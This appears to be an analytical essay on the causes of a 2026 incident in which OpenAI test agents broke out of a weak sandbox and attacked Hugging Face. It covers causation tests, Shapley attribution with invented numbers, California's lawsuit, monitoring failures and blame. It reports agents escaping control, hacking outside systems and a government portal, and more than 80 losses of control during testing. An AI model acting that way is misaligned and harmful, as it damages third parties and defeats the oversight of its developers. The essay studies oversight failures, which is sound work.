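Finally, one cause can produce another. Competition may lead a firm to write looser rules, as Anthropic did when it dropped its pledge to pause, partly because rivals might carry on. An investigator who looks only at the day of a release will then find that the company followed its rules, and will blame the rules. If the company tightens them, competition may lead it to loosen them again.

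### The but-for test

Under the but-for test, a factor caused a failure if the failure would not have happened without it. Courts use the test constantly, and it works well when each cause is necessary. In the case of the silent alarm, it gives the absurd result that neither the switched-off alarm nor the lack of anyone on duty was a cause, although together they fully explain the failure. If the alarm had been on, nobody would have heard it, and if somebody had been on duty, there would have been nothing to hear.

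Lawyers know this problem from cases in which two fires merge and burn down a house that either fire alone would have destroyed. The American legal scholar Richard Wright developed one solution in the 1980s. Under his test, a factor is a cause if it was a necessary part of a set of conditions that actually existed and were together enough to produce the result. The dead alarm and the misbehaving agent were together enough for an unnoticed escape, and the agent alone would not have been, so the dead alarm is a cause. The empty chair is a cause for the same reason. Wright's test doesn't measure how much each one mattered.

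The but-for test also requires a guess about events that never happened, in this case whether stopping the run on 27 June would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's repairs in early July held for only about a day. If staff had stopped the run in June and then made the same repairs, they might only have changed when the attack happened. To prevent it, someone would probably also have had to realise that the agents themselves were the problem.

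### Klitgaard's formula for corruption

Robert Klitgaard, an American economist, offered an early and influential account of causes combining in *Controlling Corruption* (1988). He summarised it as

corruption = monopoly + discretion − accountability.

An official is most tempted to take bribes when she alone can grant a permit, can decide freely who gets one, and answers to nobody. Much of this carries over to AI developers. A developer has something like a monopoly on judging its own models, since it runs most of the tests and holds the records. Outside evaluators weaken that monopoly only to the extent that the developer gives them access.

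The formula is a memory aid and should not be read as arithmetic. Addition implies that the same cut in discretion always helps equally, but discretion probably matters much more when accountability is weak. The formula also has no term for what the official gains or loses, though Klitgaard discussed pay and penalties elsewhere in the book. Finally, the formula describes corruption, which is deliberate, while the staff who let the June test continue may have made an honest mistake.

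His remedies were more flexible than the formula. In one of his main cases, a new head of the Philippine tax bureau in the 1970s collected information on suspect officials, punished some senior ones, rewarded good work and reduced the room for private bargaining over tax bills. These changes were made together, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

### An invented example

The table illustrates this difficulty with invented numbers for a developer that can have three weaknesses: too much discretion (D), weak accountability (A) and bad incentives (I). It gives the chance of a serious oversight failure in a year.

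| Weaknesses present | Chance of failure |
|---|---|
| None | 2% |
| D | 5% |
| A | 5% |
| I | 8% |
| D and A | 15% |
| D and I | 20% |
| A and I | 15% |
| D, A and I | 40% |

A company with all three weaknesses has a 40 percent risk of failure, 38 points above the 2 percent baseline. Fixing discretion lowers the risk to 15 percent, a reduction of 25 points. Fixing accountability instead lowers it by 20 points, and fixing incentives by 25. These reductions add up to 70 points, almost twice the excess risk. They overlap because fixing either of two weaknesses prevents the failures that require both.

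Adding each weakness separately to a company that has none gives the opposite error. Discretion alone adds 3 points, accountability 3 and incentives 6, for a total of 12. The other 26 points arise only when weaknesses are combined, so they can't be attributed to any one of them.

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley published a way of dividing such a total in 1953. His method adds the causes one at a time, in every possible order, and averages what each contributes. Three causes have six orders. Discretion comes first in two of them and adds 3 points each time. It adds 10 when it follows accountability alone, 12 when it follows incentives alone, and 25 in each of the two orders where it comes last. The average is

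(3 + 3 + 10 + 12 + 25 + 25)/6 = 13.

The same calculation gives 10.5 points for accountability and 14.5 for incentives. The three shares add up to exactly 38.

Incentives have the largest share, but they are not necessarily the best thing to fix. Suppose that repairing discretion costs $10 million, accountability $4 million and incentives $20 million, and that a failure would cost $100 million. Each percentage point of risk is then $1 million of expected harm.

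| What the company fixes | Remaining risk | Cost of repairs, $m | Expected harm, $m | Total, $m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40% | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| D | 15% | 10 | 15 | 25 |
| A | 20% | 4 | 20 | 24 |
| I | 15% | 20 | 15 | 35 |
| D and A | 8% | 14 | 8 | 22 |
| D and I | 5% | 30 | 5 | 35 |
| A and I | 5% | 24 | 5 | 29 |
| All three | 2% | 34 | 2 | 36 |

Accountability is the cheapest single factor to fix, and it has the smallest share of the risk. The cheapest plan overall fixes discretion and accountability and leaves the incentives alone. If a failure cost $1 billion instead, fixing all three would be best, at a total of $54 million. But bad incentives can lead a company to leave them unfixed. A company that expected to pay only a tenth of that $1 billion would still fix only discretion and accountability, because the rest of the harm would fall on other people.

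Costs at real developers are hard to determine. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI called its tougher security standards costly and said they use a meaningful amount of computing power, but it gave no figure for the cost. A pause rule for on-call staff presumably costs far less than new sandboxes for every experiment.

The example also assumes that the weaknesses are independent. If competition has a 50 percent chance of loosening any stricter rules the company writes, fixing discretion alone lowers the expected risk from 40 percent to 27.5 percent instead of 15, a reduction of 12.5 points rather than 25. Fixing incentives still lowers the risk by 25 points, so a cause that produces other causes deserves more attention than its share suggests.

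Nobody has a table like the first one for a real developer. An investigator of a single incident sees only one row, with that company's weaknesses and the outcome. She has to estimate the other seven from theory, similar cases or guesswork.

### The Hugging Face incident

The Hugging Face case offers some evidence of all three weaknesses. Staff had the discretion to let the June test continue. No one has publicly identified the person who approved the July restart, which suggests weak accountability, though the company may know who it was. Executives had cited the release timetable when two employees warned them about monitoring.

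That last piece of evidence is the most striking, but it is several steps away from the attack. Listening to the employees would have prevented the attack only if the monitoring they wanted had covered the tests in question, it had raised an alert in time, and someone had acted on the alert. The last step is the most doubtful, given how staff responded to the June alert. If the chances of the three steps were 80, 80 and 50 percent, the executives would have had about a one in three chance of preventing the attack by listening to the employees. On those numbers, the timetable was a contributing cause that made the failure more likely, but not the deciding one.

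Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, puts more weight on the technology. In a post quoted by Common Dreams, she objected to talk of "rogue" AI because it confuses autonomy with "faulty reward functions". A reward function is the scoring rule a developer uses in training to encourage some behaviour. She added that very few people understand the limits of sandboxes. Her objection is useful, but people at OpenAI also chose the scoring rules and the sandbox, so those earlier decisions need explaining too.

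### California's complaint

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. The defendants are the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, the company it controls, and up to 100 others whom the state may name later. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack on Hugging Face "the predictable result of an internal culture" that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety and accountability.

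The complaint alleges that OpenAI knew certain models were dangerous, tested them in an environment they could break out of, deliberately removed protections, and told the public that such tests were strictly controlled. The state makes these allegations "on information and belief", which means it believes they are true but has not yet proved them.

California's lawsuit alleges that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, by making misleading statements about safety and letting agents into other people's systems. It also alleges that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, which in California means something that harms a whole community or a considerable number of people. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the state argues that the potential harm of unsafe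 testing outweighs its social value.

Much of the evidence comes from OpenAI. According to the complaint, as described in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the company told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. IBTimes UK cautions that the company reported these cases itself and that nobody has separately confirmed 80 cyberattacks. The gap between the two numbers may be damaging for OpenAI, or the undisclosed incidents may be mostly minor.

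In June, a month before the attack on Hugging Face, an OpenAI agent hacked into an Australian government health statistics portal. If OpenAI staff knew about this in June, they had a very clear warning. But the complaint says that OpenAI and others identified similar attacks after July, which suggests that this one may have gone unnoticed at the time. It would then be evidence of poor monitoring rather than of a warning that somebody chose to ignore.

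The complaint leaves the cause open by alleging that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs of trouble in the weeks before the attack. Ignoring them would suggest a problem with incentives, while missing them would suggest poor understanding. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies. If that is true, too much discretion was less of a problem than it seems, because a rule existed and somebody failed to follow it.

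The state's account of how OpenAI found out is also disputable. The state writes that OpenAI claims to have learned that it had lost control only after Hugging Face informed it of the attack. In OpenAI's chronology, an alert about its own systems led staff to the agents, and the staff then contacted Hugging Face. Hugging Face had publicly announced the attack by then, so the two versions may partly describe the same events.

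California wants a court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and remove the danger. It also wants restitution, any profits OpenAI made from the practices, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each of two defendants, the penalty would be $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. The penalty could be far larger if the court instead counted, for instance, the customers who saw a misleading statement. The court orders and the claim on profits seem more likely than the penalty to change what the company does.

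### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the lawsuit appeared to single the company out "over a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab". He pointed to the detailed reports it had published and the safeguards it had strengthened (Associated Press, in KSL's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He also denied stonewalling the state. He said OpenAI had briefed Bonta's office several times and had found no other incident as severe as Hugging Face (Myrow, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*). The state says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages (Myrow, 2026).

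The point about other companies has some merit. Models from every developer tested have misbehaved, and METR has told Congress that many developers rely mainly on other AI systems or on written instructions to keep test models in check (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*). But a problem can be common because every company has the same bad habit. The point therefore counts against the claim that OpenAI's culture is unique, but much less against the claim that its culture contributed.

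So far, California has sued only OpenAI over this kind of incident. But Bonta said in September that his office was also examining Anthropic, according to TheWrap, and *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) describes broader monitoring of the industry.

OpenAI's earlier description of the attack was less defensive. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* quotes the company calling the attack evidence of what capable agents can do "without proper safeguards". That explanation includes two causes, the agents' capability and the lack of proper safeguards, and OpenAI controlled the safeguards.

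No court has ruled on either claim. Bonta defended the suit in his newsletter on 22 November, and Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety* did not mention any action by the court.

### Evidence that would separate the explanations

"Culture" is hard to test because almost any bad decision fits it. The narrower explanations make different predictions about what OpenAI's records contain.

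| Explanation | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Too much discretion | No rule told on-call staff when to stop a test | A rule required a stop and staff broke it |
| Weak accountability | Nobody with the power to reverse the June decision had to look at it | Such a person promptly examined the reasons and approved them |
| Bad incentives | Someone rejected a pause or better monitoring because of a deadline | Tests with no deadline had the same gaps |
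| Poor understanding | Messages from the time explain why the activity seemed harmless | Staff described the danger correctly and carried on |
| Unusually difficult models | Other companies' models escape far less often from a copy of the same environment | Older and weaker models escape from it too |

Several of these explanations could be true at once. A message that reads "this looks odd, but we have no time to investigate" would be evidence of both bad incentives and poor understanding.

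Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that the lawsuit might produce a fuller account of what happened, because each side can demand documents and testimony from the other during discovery. The public may see little of it if the two sides settle before a trial. Fifteen other states have demanded that OpenAI preserve its records of the incident, which makes it more likely that the evidence will survive.

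OpenAI has to choose its repairs before the causes of the failure are known, so it makes sense to start with measures that would help under several explanations. A rule that a test stops unless someone can justify continuing helps staff who don't understand what they are seeing. It also lets staff who feel pressed for time stop without having to defend the decision. The rule helps less if executives are willing to scrap it when a launch runs late, so outsiders would learn something from watching whether executives keep it during a delay.

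### Causing a failure and being to blame for it

Blame depends on what someone knew or should have known, what she was free to do and how hard it would have been to do better. An engineer who gives many tests a shared login because her instructions require it may help to cause a break-in without deserving blame. An engineer who dismisses an alert without reading it behaves worse, even if the alert turns out to be false and she causes no harm.

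In large organisations it can also be hard to find anyone who deserves much blame. The political theorist Dennis Thompson named this the problem of many hands in 1980. When many people contribute to a decision, each can point to someone else whose part was larger. At OpenAI, several teams dealt with signs of trouble between May and July, and each may have known only part of what was happening.

Suppose five people each have an independent, even chance of spotting a danger and stopping it. All five will miss it about 3 times in 100. When that happens, the failure is rare and serious, but each person's part in it is ordinary, and she can truthfully say that half of her colleagues would have done the same in her place.

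Holding the company responsible avoids dividing the blame, and California has done this by suing two corporate bodies and no named employee. A company can pay for damage and change its procedures. But shareholders and a nonprofit would bear the cost of any penalty, while the executive who set the timetable might lose nothing. Another option is to hold senior people responsible for how they arranged the work. The person who let on-call staff make such a decision alone, without a rule or a second opinion, had more control over the result than whoever was on duty.

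Hindsight makes people look more careless. In a 1975 experiment, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. He told some of them how it had ended, and asked all of them how likely the various outcomes had been. People tended to rate an outcome as more likely if he had told them it was the real one, even when he asked them to answer as if they had not known.

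California's claim that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" is open to this objection. It was foreseeable that hacking agents would sooner or later get out of a weak test environment, but much harder to foresee that one particular run would lead to an attack on Hugging Face. To show that the company was careless, the state may need only to show that an escape was foreseeable at some point. Anyone judging the staff on duty should ask whether they could have foreseen that this run would lead to the attack.

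An unlikely disaster can still be a good reason to act. Suppose that one in 1,000 alerts like the June one leads to a $100 million break-in, and that stopping a test costs $50,000. The expected loss from ignoring the alert is $100,000, so staff should stop the test, even though 999 out of 1,000 stops will turn out to have been unnecessary. Letting the test run is a mistake, but an easy one to make, because it will almost always seem right afterwards.

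One way to reduce hindsight bias would be to mix the June logs with logs from harmless tests, give them to engineers who do not know the outcome, and ask which tests they would stop. The logs would need some disguise because the case received so much publicity. If most of the engineers let the June run continue, punishing the people on duty would be unfair and would probably not help.

### When remedies get in each other's way

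A company with several weaknesses may want several remedies, but they do not always work well together. Punishment is meant to strengthen accountability, but it can also discourage staff from reporting mistakes that managers need to know about. Suppose staff make 100 dangerous mistakes a year and report 80 of them. After the company begins to punish mistakes, staff take more care and make only 50, but out of fear they report only 15 of those. Unreported mistakes have risen from 20 to 35, even though the total has halved.

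In the 1990s, Amy Edmondson, who studies organisations at Harvard, expected hospital units with better teamwork to make fewer drug errors, but found that they recorded more. Further research suggested that nurses in those units were more willing to report their errors. Her study covered only eight units, but it is a good reason to be suspicious of a department that reports no errors.

Strict rules can turn into box-ticking. OpenAI has a sensible new default of pausing work over a serious alert unless the team can quickly show that the alert is false. But if 95 of every 100 alerts are false, a tired engineer may learn to write "false alarm" on all of them because that will usually be right. Somebody would need to recheck a sample of the dismissed alerts, which brings back some of the judgement that the rule was meant to replace.

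The threat of lawsuits can also discourage written records. A named person who must explain each risky decision in writing is easier to hold to account, but the explanation may later help a plaintiff, so a cautious lawyer might advise staff to write as little as possible. OpenAI's disclosures have become evidence against it, and other developers may conclude that they should publish less. But the complaint also accuses OpenAI of disclosing too few incidents, which gives them a reason to hesitate before cutting back. A law requiring the same reports from every developer would help more, because no company would then expose itself by being unusually frank.

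### Investigation without blame, or punishment?

Aviation deals with part of this conflict by separating accident investigation from punishment and compensation. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents to find out how to prevent the next one. American law keeps the board's conclusions about the cause out of lawsuits for damages, so investigators do not have to write with a trial in mind. Other authorities can still punish a reckless pilot and victims can sue, but they have to make their own case.

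Frontier AI has no such body. METR's investigation left out what OpenAI's staff had known. California's lawyers want to find out, but they need to win a case, so OpenAI's lawyers have strong reason to advise its staff to say little. An engineer who let the test continue in June could probably teach other developers more than anyone else could about why that decision seemed reasonable, but at present she would be taking a considerable risk by explaining it.

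Removing blame altogether would go too far. It suits people who want to avoid accidents but don't know how. An executive who understands a danger and accepts it for the sake of a launch has nothing to learn from an investigation and needs a reason to choose differently. Removing blame could also be unfair to the people whose systems were attacked, who may reasonably want more than a list of lessons.

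Many safety specialists prefer a compromise called a just culture, which protects honest mistakes and punishes recklessness and concealment. The line between a mistake and recklessness is often unclear, and a company's executives should not draw it when their own decisions are involved. Even so, under this principle the on-call staff should be protected if they reported honestly what they saw and why they let the test continue. The executives who received a written warning about monitoring had more time, more power and better information, so it is reasonable to ask them to justify their response to someone who can penalize them.
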